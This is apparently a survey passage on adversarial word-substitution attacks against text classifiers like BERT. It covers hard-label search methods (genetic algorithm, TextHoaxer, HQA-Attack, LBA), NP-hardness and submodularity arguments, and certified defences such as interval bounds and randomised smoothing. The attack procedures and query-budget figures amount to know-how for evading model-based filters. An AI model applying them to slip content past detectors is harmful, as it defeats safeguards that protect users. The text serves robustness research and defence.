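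Liu, Lu and colleagues justify the ranking partly by the four IMDB reviews, in which similarity fell as the number of changed words grew. They expect that making fewer changes will raise the similarity. But the similarity was measured as an attack added replacements to a single text, so the fall is unsurprising. It doesn't show that among different adversarial versions of one text, the version with fewer changes is more similar to the original. The T5 results on Yahoo questions show that an attack can change more words and still get a higher similarity score.

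Their other reasons are practical. Comparing texts on two objectives is simpler than on three, and the number of changed words limits the set to n + 1 members. The ranking also produces a single answer. If f₂ and f₃ had equal rank, both "quaint film, slight plot" and "pleasant movie, slight plot" would remain, because one has fewer changes and the other is more similar. The attacker would then have to decide how much added similarity justifies an extra change.

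### A weighted score with a query budget

Guo and colleagues make that decision with fixed weights. Their 2026 attack, LBA, maximises a quality score Q subject to a changed label and a limit η on the number of queries. The score is

Q = 0.25 S + 0.50 C + 0.15 G + 0.10 P.

S is the cosine similarity to the original. C measures how far the attack has reduced the share of changed words since its random start. G is 0 if the new text has more grammatical errors than the current one, and 1 otherwise. P is based on perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model and is low for fluent sentences.

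As printed, P is larger for texts with higher perplexity, so a positive weight would reward clumsy sentences, which is the opposite of the intended effect. The formula is probably missing a minus sign, though the code may be correct.

The largest weight goes to the number of changed words. Suppose the random start in the example changed all three replaceable words, C is the share of those changes that the attack has undone, and all texts are equally fluent and grammatical. The parts of the score that differ are then

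- 0.25 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 2/3 ≈ 0.56 for "quaint film, slight plot";
- 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 1/3 ≈ 0.40 for "pleasant movie, slight plot".

LBA's score is therefore higher for "quaint". Restoring one more word adds 0.17 to the score, as much as raising the cosine by 0.67. The weights were set by testing how sensitive the results were to them, first dividing the total between similarity and fluency and then dividing each share within its group.

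The results against BERT reflect these priorities. With 150 queries per short film review, LBA and HQA-Attack both reached a similarity of about 0.874, but LBA changed 12.1% of the words and HQA-Attack changed 14.4%. LBA's texts also had lower perplexity and fewer new grammatical errors. Results on AG's News were similar with 300 queries per item. At these budgets, LBA's advantage was almost entirely in qualities that the plain formula leaves out.

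Unlike the other conditions, the limit on queries depends on how the attacker searches as well as on the text. An attacker who queries the 18 candidates from most to least similar finds the optimum by the fifth query at the latest. An attacker who queries them in the reverse order needs at least 14 queries. With a budget of 10, only the first attacker finds the optimum.

Query limits also vary widely between papers. Li and colleagues allow 50 queries per word, partly because almost no classifier could withstand an unlimited number. That comes to about 2,200 queries for an average AG's News item and 10,400 for an average IMDB review, whereas HQA-Attack has a flat limit of 1,000.

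The table compares the answers that the different formulations give in the worked example.

| Formulation | Answer | Words changed | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest similarity | pleasant movie, slight plot | 2 | 0.95 |
| Any similarity of at least 0.90 | any of four texts | 1 to 3 | 0.90 to 0.95 |
| Fewest changed words | quaint film, slight plot, or charming film, flimsy plot | 1 | 0.90 or 0.88 |
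| Highest wrong-label probability, at most two changes | quaint film, flimsy plot | 2 | 0.78 |
| HydraText's ranking | quaint film, slight plot | 1 | 0.90 |
| LBA's score, with equal fluency | quaint film, slight plot | 1 | 0.90 |

### Whether attackers need to stay close

All these formulations limit or reward closeness to the original. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, doubt that this suits security research. They point out that researchers also use adversarial texts to evaluate models, explain their behaviour and enlarge training data, and that most papers mix these purposes. They argue that security research should use security tasks and start from what real attackers want, instead of developing impractical methods. They released Advbench, a collection of security datasets, along with a simple attack based on hand-written rules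 that they found had more practical value.

Spam illustrates their argument well. A spammer wants a message to pass the filter and the recipient to act on it. The recipient never sees an earlier version, so the message doesn't need to resemble one. Liu, Lu and colleagues mention that spammers can get past many filters by adding words typical of legitimate mail. The word-substitution formula excludes this method because every candidate has the same number of words as the original.

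Morris and colleagues give the example of people who download an illegally shared PDF. These readers may realise that someone has changed the text to avoid detection, but they care only that the content is intact. The attacker therefore has to preserve the meaning but doesn't need to hide the changes.

Liu, Lu and colleagues argue that practical attackers do need inconspicuous changes, since obvious ones may not get past automatic detectors or human readers. This is plausible for a platform with moderators, but a moderator sees only the altered text and so judges whether it looks odd, not how similar it is to the original. In one example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction". Only one word differs, but a reader would probably notice it.

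Liu and colleagues reply to Chen, Gao and colleagues in an appendix to the HQA-Attack paper. They accept that the objection may be reasonable for security but say it does not apply to evaluation, explanation or data augmentation. They say they aim to measure how robust models are and then make them more robust by training on high-quality adversarial examples. They add that the rule-based attack's texts seem unsuitable for these purposes.

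Some evidence supports this reply in the case of training. Morris and colleagues found that training on TextFooler's examples lowered a model's accuracy, while training on examples from their stricter version did not. This is probably because the added texts keep their original labels. Many readers would call "A quaint movie with a flimsy plot" a negative review, so training a classifier to label it positive teaches it a mistake. "A pleasant movie with a slight plot" is a safer addition. HQA-Attack lacks this support because Liu and colleagues tested it against models hardened by other methods and did not report training a model on its examples.

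Training and evaluation strictly require only that the correct label stays the same, and keeping the texts similar is an indirect way to achieve this. Maximising similarity is also useful for evaluation because s* shows how small a change is enough to fool the classifier on each text.

The reply does less to justify combining maximum similarity with hard-label access. Developers who evaluate or train their own classifier can see its probabilities, and usually its parameters, so they don't need to work from the label alone. Liu and colleagues answer that hard-label attacks better simulate what an actual attacker can do. But by the argument they partly accept, an actual attacker may not need to stay close to an original text.

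## How hard the problem is to solve exactly

An attacker can find the optimum x* with certainty by sorting all candidates from most to least similar to the original and querying the victim classifier in that order. The first candidate that changes the predicted label is the optimum, because every more similar candidate left the label unchanged. Computing similarities requires no queries, so the attacker queries only the candidates up to and including x*.

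In the worked example about the charming film, this takes at most four queries, not counting the original. With ten replaceable words and 50 synonyms each, there are 500 one-word changes, 112,500 two-word changes and 15 million three-word changes. If texts with fewer changes come first in the order, a budget of 1,000 queries covers all the one-word changes but less than 0.5% of the two-word changes. Sorting is also impractical, because an encoder that processed a million texts per second would need about 3,800 years for all 1.2 × 10^17 candidates.

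An attacker who sees only labels and knows nothing else about the victim must query x* and every candidate more similar than x* to be certain that x* is the optimum. Suppose the attacker has found an adversarial example with similarity 0.90 but has not queried a candidate at 0.93. That candidate might also change the label, which would make it a better solution.

### NP-hardness

An attacker who knows all the classifier's weights needs no queries and might find a shortcut, but probably no shortcut works quickly for every classifier. The evidence comes from the theory of NP-hard problems. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every question in NP. Nobody has found a fast method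 for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also solve a problem already known to be NP-hard. Lei and colleagues' proof uses subset sum, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. For the numbers 3, 7 and 12, the answer is yes if the target is 15, because 3 + 12 = 15, and no if the target is 14.

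Subset sum asks whether some of a given set of numbers add up to a target. It can be turned into an attack on a text with one word per number. Each original word has a vector with its number as the first entry and zeros elsewhere, and its only substitute has a vector of zeros, so replacing a word removes its number from the sum. The classifier adds up the word vectors, and its score for the wrong label rises as the sum gets closer to the target. Suppose the target is 15 and all the numbers except 7 add up to 15. The attacker then gets the best possible score by replacing only the word for 7. If the target is 14 and no selection of the numbers adds up to it, even the best candidate misses, in this example by 1. A fast way to find the highest-scoring candidate would therefore also solve subset sum quickly.

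The formula in the proof maximises the distance from the target, but the accompanying text describes minimising it. Maximising it would be easy, because with positive numbers the attacker need only compare keeping every word with replacing every word. With the formula corrected, the proof shows that the problem is hard in general. However, the corrected score is concave, so the proof does not support the further claim that the problem is hard even for some convex classifiers.

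Lei and colleagues maximise the probability of a wrong label when at most m words may change, whereas the formula for x* maximises similarity among texts whose label has changed. Suppose similarity depends only on the number of changed words, for example as 1 − k/n for k changes in a text of n words. Both problems then include the question of whether any candidate with at most m changed words gets a different label.

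With two labels, solving the first problem answers this question by showing whether the highest wrong-label probability exceeds one half. Solving the second answers it by showing whether the optimal similarity, s*, is at least 1 − m/n.

Deciding whether any candidate changes the label is itself NP-hard. Suppose the classifier adds up a whole number for each word and changes its label exactly when the sum is within 0.5 of a target. If the attacker may change every word, deciding whether any candidate changes the label is the subset-sum problem, except when the original text already hits the target, where the answer is yes without a search. This holds however the attacker measures similarity. Any method that returns x*, or reports that there is none, also reveals whether an adversarial example exists, so finding x* is NP-hard, including when similarity is the Universal Sentence Encoder's cosine.

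NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and the problem is easy to solve exactly for some classifiers. In the worked example, the word weights and similarity losses add up across words, and every loss is a multiple of 0.01. The attacker can therefore go through the text word by word and record the lowest total weight for each possible total loss from 0 to 1. A text of 200 words with 50 synonyms each would take about a million steps. This method doesn't work for BERT and the sentence encoder because their outputs are not sums over individual words.

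### Checking a fixed number of changes

The problem also becomes easier if the attacker may change only a few words. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022) show in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* that, for any fixed limit r on the number of changes, a computer can check all the candidates in polynomial time. A text of n words with at most v choices per word has at most about (nv)^r candidates, so raising the limit by one multiplies this bound by nv.

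This check covered 200 texts per dataset, with five synonyms per word and BERT as one of the victim models. The table shows the share of texts for which no candidate within the limit changed the label.

| Dataset | 1 change | 2 changes | 3 changes | 4 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (MR) | 80.0% | 60.0% | 43.5% | 32.5% |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 87.3% | 74.1% | 61.5% | not reported |
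| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 28.6% | 12.0% | 7.6% | 6.4% |

Proving that an IMDB review had no adversarial example took an average of 3 seconds for one word change, 4 minutes for two and 1 hour 47 minutes for three. Yang and colleagues did not report results for four changes because the check took too long. Their attack on BERT needed an average of 4.5 changes per IMDB review, so the exhaustive check stops just short of the number of changes that many adversarial examples need.

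### Submodularity and the greedy guarantee

When an exact solution takes too long, a fast method may still come with a guarantee of how close it gets. Let F(S) be the highest wrong-label score that an attacker can reach by changing only the words at the positions in a set S. F is submodular if each additional position helps less when the attacker has already changed others. Formally, for any sets A ⊆ B and any position i outside B,

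F(A ∪ {i}) − F(A) ≥ F(B ∪ {i}) − F(B).

A greedy attack starts with no changes and repeatedly adds the position that raises the score most. If F is submodular, never negative, and never falls when the attacker adds a position, m greedy steps reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest score possible with m changes. At each step, adding every position in the best set of m would close the remaining gap to that highest score. Because gains diminish, the gains from adding those positions separately sum to at least the gap, so the greedy choice closes at least 1/m of it. After m steps, at most (1 − 1/m)^m of the original gap is left, which is less than 1/e.

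Lei and colleagues prove submodularity for two simplified networks. The first is a convolutional network, which applies a set of filters to short windows of words and keeps each filter's strongest response. The proof assumes that the windows don't overlap, the output weights aren't negative, and the attacker uses only substitutions that don't lower any filter's response. Suppose a filter's strongest response is 2, and one substitution produces a response of 5 and another 6. The second raises the maximum by 4 on its own but by only 1 after the first, so its gain diminishes.

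The second is a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and carries a summary forward. The summary must be a single number, the weights on it must be positive, and the activation function must be non-decreasing and concave. This excludes the common ReLU function, which is convex.

The classifiers in the paper's experiments don't meet these conditions. The recurrent network had 512 hidden units instead of one, and the convolutional network used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network and which the theorem doesn't cover. The guarantee also assumes the attacker can compute F(S), which is a maximum over all combinations of substitutes at the chosen positions.

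Liu, Lu and colleagues show that the property fails for BERT. In their example, the attacker wants a BERT model trained on IMDB to label a text negative, and can swap in the words "cinema" and "get".

| Substitutes used | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.00002432 |
| "get" | 0.00002724 |
| "cinema" | 0.00002664 |
| "cinema" and "get" | 0.00003141 |

Adding "get" raises the probability by 0.00000292 on its own and by 0.00000477 after "cinema". Submodularity requires the second gain to be no larger than the first, but it is 63% larger. The probabilities are tiny, but a single violation rules out submodularity.

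In tests on 100 texts from each of three datasets, each with a different victim model, only one of the 300 texts had a submodular objective. One victim was a word-level convolutional network, so submodularity seems to disappear even for that type of network without the simplifying conditions.

### Local search

Liu, Lu and colleagues propose a local search that considers, at each step, every way to replace an original word, restore one, or swap one substitute for another. It makes the change that raises the wrong-label score most, and stops when no single change raises that score.

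The theorem bounds the search's result for any objective, with a correction for how far the objective is from submodular. If the objective is submodular, the set the search chooses or its complement reaches at least a third of the highest possible score. If some word also has more than two substitutes, the search's own result reaches at least half. Submodular objectives were so rare in the paper's test that the correction nearly always matters.

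Computing the bound for one film review required listing every candidate. The bound was very close to 0.5, and the search did much better, almost reaching the true maximum. However, listing every candidate already reveals the optimum, so this calculation can't serve as a practical guarantee for long texts. The experiments provide stronger evidence for local search, which had a higher success rate than the original search method in 25 of 26 test settings. Against BERT on MR, it succeeded on 92.9% of reviews with an average of 614 queries, while TextFooler's search succeeded on 78.6% with an average of 128.

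These guarantees do not ensure that the label changes. With two labels, the wrong one needs a probability above 50%. If the best candidate reaches 70%, the greedy method, which guarantees 63% of the best, might stop at 44% and leave the label unchanged. Its guarantee ensures a changed label only if the best candidate reaches more than about 79%. A guarantee of half the best can never ensure this, because half of 100% is 50%. Lei and colleagues' theorem for the convolutional network is even weaker in this respect, because it applies to the raw output score before the network turns it into a probability.

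A high wrong-label probability also does not imply high similarity, as Liu, Lu and colleagues saw on their four IMDB reviews. A guarantee for x* would have to bound the similarity itself.

### Bounds from both sides

The similarity of any adversarial example is a lower bound on s*, but an upper bound requires a proof that no candidate in some region changes the label. If the region contains every candidate with a similarity above 0.96, then s* is at most 0.96.

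Suppose an attack on the worked example stops at "quaint film, slight plot", with a similarity of 0.90, and someone proves that the label stays positive as long as the text keeps "charming" and doesn't use "flimsy". Any adversarial example must then use "pleasant", "quaint" or "flimsy", and the most similar candidate with one of these words has a similarity of 0.96. So s* lies between 0.90 and 0.96, and its true value is 0.95.

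Random testing can't replace a proof that no adversarial example exists. Yang and colleagues drew 5,000 random candidates for each of 1,000 texts, with up to a quarter of the words changed. In 90.7% of IMDB reviews, BERT kept the correct label on more than 90% of the candidates, but Yang and colleagues' attack still found an adversarial example for 89.9% of the reviews. If all 5,000 candidates for a text keep its label, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 0.06% of all possible candidates change it. For a text with 1.2 × 10^17 candidates, that still allows up to about 70 trillion adversarial examples.

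### Interval bounds

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, prove robustness without listing the candidates. This matters because an IMDB review in their setting has a median of 10^31 candidates. Their method, interval bound propagation, replaces each number in the network with a range that contains its value for every candidate:

1. For each word, find the smallest and largest value of every vector entry among the permitted words.
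2. Pass these ranges through the network. The range of a sum runs from the sum of the lower ends to the sum of the upper ends. For a product, compute the four products of the ends and take the smallest and largest.
3. If the correct label wins for every value in the final range, no candidate can change the prediction.

In the worked example without "pleasant", "quaint" and "flimsy", the first word contributes 2.0, the second between −0.3 and 0, and the third between −1.6 and −1.0. The total is always positive, between 0.1 and 1.0, so the label can't change.

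The ranges are often too wide because they treat each entry of a vector separately. Suppose two synonyms have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the classifier predicts "positive" if the entries add up to more than 0.5. Both words give a sum of 1, so both are classified as positive. But each entry ranges from 0 to 1, so the ranges allow any sum from 0 to 2, including sums below 0.5, and the proof fails.

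Jia and colleagues reduce this problem by training the network to have narrow ranges. They minimise a weighted sum of the ordinary error and the upper bound on the worst-case error, and gradually widen the ranges to full size during training. On IMDB, models trained this way were 75% accurate on texts altered by an attack, compared with 8% for ordinary models and 35% for models trained on randomly altered texts. These figures measure accuracy under a particular attack, not the share of texts with a proof.

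### The maximal safe radius

In *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020) compute upper and lower bounds on the maximal safe radius, which is the distance from the original text to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. They use distance between word vectors instead of sentence similarity. Computing the radius exactly for a neural network is also NP-hard.

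Because a larger distance means less similarity, the bounds are reversed. An adversarial example gives an upper bound on the radius, and a proof gives a lower bound. La Malfa and colleagues look for adversarial examples with Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on the substitutions that most reduce the classifier's confidence. To prove a lower bound, they enclose each activation function between two straight lines and pass these limits through the network.

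They report average bounds for one-word substitutions as fractions of the largest possible distance. On film reviews from the SST dataset, with 50-dimensional GloVe vectors, the lower bound was 0.007 and the upper bound was 0.646. The upper bound is 92 times the lower partly because they entered a distance of 1 whenever the search found no adversarial substitution. Their results suggest that it found one for 37.4% of the words. The other 62.6% would then add 0.626 to the average, and the substitutions found would lie at an average distance of about 0.05, which is still about seven times the lower bound.

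The lower bound is conservative partly because it covers every point in the vector space, including points that correspond to no word. On some IMDB reviews, it was still large enough to prove that replacing a certain word with any other word could not change the prediction. A weakness of the upper bound is that the search used to find it is not limited to synonyms. For example, in "it's not horrible just horribly mediocre", the search replaced "horrible" with "gratifying" and "horribly" with "decently".

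### Randomised smoothing

Interval bounds work poorly on deep networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result for BERT, because the intervals grow exponentially with the number of layers. In *SAFER*, Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) use only the network's outputs. They build a new classifier that randomly replaces words in a text many times, runs the original classifier on each version, and returns the most common label.

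Each word has a set of random replacements, which is larger than its synonym set. If an attacker swaps a word for a synonym, the random replacements come from the synonym's set instead, but the two sets overlap. Let q_i be the smallest overlap, as a share of the set, between the i-th word's set and that of any of its synonyms. An attack on the whole text can then change the share of random versions with any given label by at most

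Q = 1 − q_1 × q_2 × … × q_n.

The correct label is safe if its share exceeds the runner-up's by more than 2Q, because the attack can lower the correct label's share by Q and raise the runner-up's by Q.

Suppose the classifier labels 80% of the random versions of a review positive and 20% negative. If five words have overlaps of 0.95 and the rest have overlaps of 1, Q is 1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 0.23. In the worst case, the shares become 57% and 43%, so the label stays positive. With ten such words, Q is 0.40, and the proof fails because the shares could become 40% and 60%.

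Long texts would nearly always fail if most words had overlaps below 1. Ye and colleagues therefore link words through chains of synonyms and give each word the 100 nearest words in its chain. If a chain has no more than 100 words, they all share the same set, so their overlap is exactly 1. However, a chain can connect unrelated words. With up to 20 words per set, a convolutional network was 88.5% accurate on IMDB, and Ye and colleagues could certify the correct label for 65.6% of reviews. With up to 100 words, these figures were 88.1% and 81.2%, but with up to 1,000 they fell to 67.5% and 65.1%.

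Certified accuracy is the share of texts that the classifier labels correctly and for which a proof rules out every adversarial candidate. Jia and colleagues' interval method reached a certified accuracy of 79.7%. With BERT, smoothing reached 87.4%, whereas ordinary BERT was 91% accurate on unaltered reviews and 20.1% accurate under TextFooler's attack. Certified accuracy was much lower on Amazon reviews, at 24.9% for smoothing and 14.0% for intervals, both with convolutional networks.

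Such a certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the original BERT may still have adversarial examples. It is also computed from random samples, so it has a small chance of being wrong, which Ye and colleagues suggest limiting to, for example, 1%. It covers only the listed synonyms, so it doesn't rule out attacks that draw on a longer list.

*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports certified accuracies of 76.5% on IMDB and 90.6% on Yelp for its method, about 7 points ahead of the next best method in its tests. The IMDB figure is lower than the 87.4% that Ye and colleagues report, so certified accuracies, like similarity scores, are not comparable across papers.

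These certificates date from 2019 to 2022 and cover models up to the size of BERT, whereas the attacks published in 2025 and 2026 also target GPT-4o. Interval bounds require a model's weights, which outsiders don't have for GPT-4o. Smoothing needs only labels and could in principle work on GPT-4o, but each text would require many queries, and the certificate would apply to the majority vote over them rather than to a single answer.

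## Searching when only the label is visible

An attacker with a few hundred queries and nothing but labels can't prove that an adversarial example is the best one. Published attacks therefore look for a good example within the budget. Most follow a scheme that Maheshwary and colleagues introduced:

1. Replace words with random synonyms until the label changes.
2. Put original words back for as long as the label stays changed.
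3. Look for better synonyms at the positions that still differ from the original.

Attacks start with many random replacements to change the label, because queries close to the original text reveal little. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *TextHacker* that most substitutions in an ordinary text leave the label unchanged, whereas substitutions in an adversarial example often switch it back. Each query made after the label has changed therefore helps to show which replacements matter.

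Suppose the random start turns the review in the worked example into "A quaint movie with a flimsy plot", which has a similarity of 0.77. Of the three ways to restore one word, restoring "slight" gives the highest similarity, 0.89, and the label stays negative, so the attack keeps that change. Restoring "charming" next would give 0.99, but the victim labels that text positive, so the attack restores "film" instead and reaches 0.90. "Quaint" is now the only substitution left, and undoing it would recreate the original, so the second stage ends after four queries. In the third stage, replacing "quaint" with "pleasant" turns the label positive again, and the search stops at 0.90, below the optimum of 0.95.

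The attack missed the optimum because it restored "film" too early. When the text was "quaint movie, slight plot", replacing "quaint" with "pleasant" would have reached the optimum in one step. Restoring "film" raised the similarity by 0.01, but the attack could not then change it back to "movie", because the third stage changes only words that still differ from the original.

In the second and third stages, the attack accepts a new text only if the victim gives it a wrong label, so it always has an adversarial example and can stop at any time. If every step must also raise the similarity, the attack can never return to an earlier text, and it must eventually stop because the number of candidates is finite. But it may stop at a local optimum, as it did here.

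Not every attack enforces both requirements. When Maheshwary and colleagues swap one synonym for another, they require the similarity to be at least as high as before. HQA-Attack restores the word that gives the most similar adversarial text, without checking that this text is more similar than the current one. Restoring a word usually raises the encoder's score, but it doesn't always. Its third stage can also lower the similarity, so the program returns the best text from the whole search, not the last one.

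### The genetic algorithm

Maheshwary and colleagues set the order of restoration once, by measuring the similarity after restoring each word on its own. They then restore the words in that order and stop at the first one that brings the original label back. In the worked example, they would restore "slight", fail with "charming" and never try "film". This leaves "quaint movie, slight plot", which happens to be a better starting point for the third stage.

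The genetic algorithm then works on a population of up to 30 texts. Each round has three operations:

- Selection draws two parent texts, with probabilities proportional to e raised to the power of their similarity.
- Crossover builds new texts by taking each word at random from one parent or the other, and keeps those with a wrong label.
- Mutation picks one replaced word in a new text and tries the original word there. If that brings back the original label, it tries every synonym and keeps the most similar text that still has a wrong label.

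The best text so far always survives to the next round. Crossover can change several words at once, so it can escape some of the local optima that trap a search that changes one word at a time. Selection only mildly favours texts with higher similarity, since a text with similarity 0.9 is 22% more likely to become a parent than one with 0.7. This preserves variety but slows the search.

The main drawback is the number of queries. With 50 synonyms, one mutation can take 51 queries, so mutating 30 texts can take 1,530, more than the entire budget of 1,000 used in later papers. Maheshwary and colleagues capped the rounds at 100 but set no limit on queries.

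They also tested the second and third stages separately against BERT. Each cell gives the mean similarity, followed by the share of words changed.

| Stages used | IMDB | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start only | 0.60 (20.1%) | 0.57 (24.3%) | 0.22 (34.6%) |
| Start and restoration | 0.80 (6.0%) | 0.74 (9.7%) | 0.26 (21.0%) |
| Start and genetic algorithm | 0.81 (4.2%) | 0.74 (7.2%) | 0.37 (18.0%) |
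| All three | 0.89 (3.1%) | 0.80 (6.7%) | 0.45 (16.7%) |

On the two sets of reviews, restoration alone achieved about the same similarity as the much more complex genetic algorithm alone. Restoration helped less on SNLI, whose sentences average eight words. In sentences this short, one or two leftover replacements lower the similarity a lot, so the choice of synonym matters more. Skipping restoration also made the genetic algorithm at least five times slower.

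### Searching with word vectors

*TextHoaxer* (Ye, Miao and colleagues, 2022) saves queries by improving a single text instead of a population. It represents the changes to that text as a perturbation matrix with one row per word. Each row is what the attack adds to that word's vector. If "charming" had the vector (2, 1) and "pleasant" had (1.5, 1.2), replacing "charming" with "pleasant" would give the row (−0.5, 0.2). An unchanged word has a row of zeros.

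The matrix entries are continuous, so the attack can adjust them with an estimated gradient. The function it optimises has three terms. The first rewards similarity between the whole texts, and the second keeps each new word close to the one it replaces. The third, a sparsity term, limits the number of changed words by pushing rows towards zero.

LeapAttack, another method from 2022, also estimates a gradient. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the attack moves the text towards the victim's decision boundary, estimates a direction there by trying random changes and combining the results (a Monte Carlo estimate), and looks for words that fit that direction. Each trial shows only whether the label changed, so a few trials give a rough direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions. There may also be no suitable synonym in that direction. Liu and colleagues argue that inaccurate gradients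 waste queries, and their experiments give this some support, since HQA-Attack does better with the same query budget.

TextHacker, an attack by Yu and colleagues, uses the labels without estimating a gradient. It keeps a table of weights for every position and synonym. When it changes a word in an adversarial example, the weight of that position falls if the label stays wrong and rises if the original label returns. The attack then concentrates on changing or restoring the words that seem least important. It minimises the share of changed words instead of maximising similarity. To escape poor local optima, it also combines pairs of adversarial texts and accepts some results that are no better than the texts they came from.

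### HQA-Attack

Restoring one word can alter how much similarity restoring another would gain, so Liu and colleagues change the attack to recompute the order of restoration after every step. When they added this to LeapAttack, its similarity against WordCNN rose from 63.2% to 65.3% on short film reviews (MR) and from 72.0% to 74.8% on AG's News, but only from 74.3% to 74.6% on Yahoo questions.

Recomputing the order can take more queries. If the attack can restore 20 replaced words one after another, it needs 20 queries when the first word it tries each time can be restored, but 210 when only the last one can.

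The third stage goes through the remaining replaced words in a random order that favours replacements already close to the original word. For each word, it takes three steps:

1. It samples five synonyms and picks as the "transition word" the one that gives the most similar adversarial text.
2. It samples five synonyms of the transition word and uses their sentence similarities to estimate a direction of improvement.
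3. Among the original word's synonyms, it picks the one closest to that direction that keeps the label wrong.

Let v̄ be the vector of the transition word and s̄ the similarity of the text that contains it. The sampled synonyms have vectors v_j and give similarities s_j. The direction is

u = Σ α_j (v_j − v̄), where α_j = (s_j − s̄) / Σ |s_l − s̄|.

For example, suppose there are two samples instead of five, the transition word has the vector (0, 0), and the text containing it has a similarity of 0.80. A synonym at (1, 0) raises this to 0.84, and one at (0, 1) lowers it to 0.78. Their weights are 2/3 and −1/3, so the direction is (2/3, −1/3), towards the first synonym and away from the second.

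For each replaced word, the first step can take 5 queries and the third 50, so one pass over ten replaced words could use 550 of the 1,000 queries. If three attempts to improve a text all fail, the program returns to an earlier adversarial example, which gives it some chance of escaping a local optimum.

Liu and colleagues tested the parts of the attack against WordCNN. The table gives the mean similarity in percent.

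| Version | MR | AG's News | Yahoo | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start only | 18.2 | 30.5 | 28.0 | 18.3 | 35.0 |
| Without restoration | 74.4 | 80.2 | 73.1 | 71.6 | 72.9 |
| With random synonym choice | 74.2 | 79.3 | 79.7 | 85.2 | 92.2 |
| Full attack | 75.1 | 82.7 | 82.4 | 87.8 | 93.1 |

On MR, removing either part lowers similarity by less than one point, so each can largely make up for the other. But on IMDB, removing restoration lowers it by 20 points. A random start changes about 31% of the words in an IMDB review, which leaves dozens of unnecessary replacements to undo.

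In the third row, the attack still restores words but then picks any synonym that keeps the label wrong. The full attack does only 0.9 to 3.4 points better, so the transition words and directions contribute little to its success. In a test against WordLSTM, using 15 samples instead of 5 to estimate the direction changed the similarity by at most 0.3 points.

HQA-Attack still clearly outperformed earlier methods. With 1,000 queries per text against BERT on AG's News, it reached a similarity of 73.8%, compared with 63.2% for TextHoaxer, 62.6% for LeapAttack and 60.5% for the genetic algorithm. It also changed fewer words (11.0%, against 15.8% for TextHoaxer). Its lead over TextHoaxer in similarity was smaller on MR (74.2% against 67.3%) and IMDB (89.2% against 84.7%).

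### Sampling with LBA

LBA, the July 2026 attack by Guo and colleagues, adapts Metropolis–Hastings sampling, which draws samples from a probability distribution that is too complicated to sample directly. The procedure starts from some text, proposes a random change and compares the probabilities of the old and new texts under the target distribution. If each change is as likely to be proposed as its reverse, the procedure always moves to a more probable text and sometimes to a less probable one. Over a long run, it visits each text in proportion to that text's probability.

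LBA proposes a change by picking a random position and a random synonym. Its target for a text x' is

π(x') = A(x') × Q(x', x),

where Q is the quality score that combines similarity, changed words and fluency. A is higher for positions where earlier changes often produced a wrong label. The attack queries the victim only when it accepts a proposal. Whenever the label is wrong, it also tries to restore original words, and it keeps the best adversarial example so far.

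LBA can escape some local optima because it can move through texts that have the original label. From "quaint film, slight plot", it could move to "pleasant film, slight plot", which the victim labels positive, and then reach the optimum by replacing "film" with "movie". But this works only if the initial adversarial example replaced "film", because LBA doesn't change any other positions.

Guo and colleagues rely on the theory that Metropolis–Hastings sampling converges if it is ergodic, which roughly means that the search can get from any text to any other and doesn't move in a fixed cycle. They write that their changing target naturally meets this condition as the attack collects more data, but the algorithm in their paper does not support this claim.

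The restriction on positions means that the search can't reach most candidates. The target also keeps changing, whereas the standard theorem assumes a fixed one. Some versions of the theorem allow changes, but they need further conditions, such as that the changes die away. LBA's formula for position j is

A = e^{f(j)} / Σ e^{f(t)},

where f(j) counts how often position j has been involved in a change of label. If two positions have counts of 10 and 7, the first gets about 20 times the weight of the second. If the counts grow to 100 and 70, it gets about 10 trillion times the weight. The target therefore tends to concentrate on one position instead of settling into a stable distribution. A also depends on which word the attack changed last, so the same text can have two different target values. This means that π isn't a distribution over texts at all.

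LBA also corrects wrongly for uneven proposals. Metropolis–Hastings sampling corrects for proposals that are more likely in one direction than in the other. LBA's acceptance formula accepts more similar texts less readily, which would be right if the attack tended to propose them. But the attack picks synonyms at random, so the correction only penalises similarity. Suppose a candidate raises the similarity from 0.80 to 0.85. The correction multiplies its chance of acceptance by e^(−0.05), or about 0.95. If the quality score was 0.70, the gain in similarity raises it by less than 2%, so overall the better text is slightly less likely to be accepted.

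Even a correct sampler would offer no guarantee after 50 or 100 queries, because the theory applies only in the long run. LBA is better understood as a randomised local search that stores useful positions, and the evidence for it is experimental.

Those results are strong when queries are scarce. The table shows the smallest budget for each dataset with BERT as the victim. The last three columns give the mean similarity and then the share of words changed.

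| Dataset | Queries | Success rate | LBA | TextHoaxer | HQA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 50 | 90.7% | 0.848 (14.0%) | 0.794 (21.6%) | 0.761 (25.2%) |
| AG's News | 100 | 78.0% | 0.850 (14.3%) | 0.788 (25.4%) | 0.718 (33.7%) |
| Yelp | 200 | 97.1% | 0.926 (8.2%) | 0.858 (17.2%) | 0.794 (23.7%) |
| IMDB | 400 | 87.3% | 0.973 (4.2%) | 0.903 (14.1%) | 0.864 (17.9%) |

With the largest query budgets, LBA kept a clear lead in similarity only on the longer texts. It scored 0.942 against TextHoaxer's 0.910 on Yelp with 600 queries, and 0.977 against 0.945 on IMDB with 1,000.

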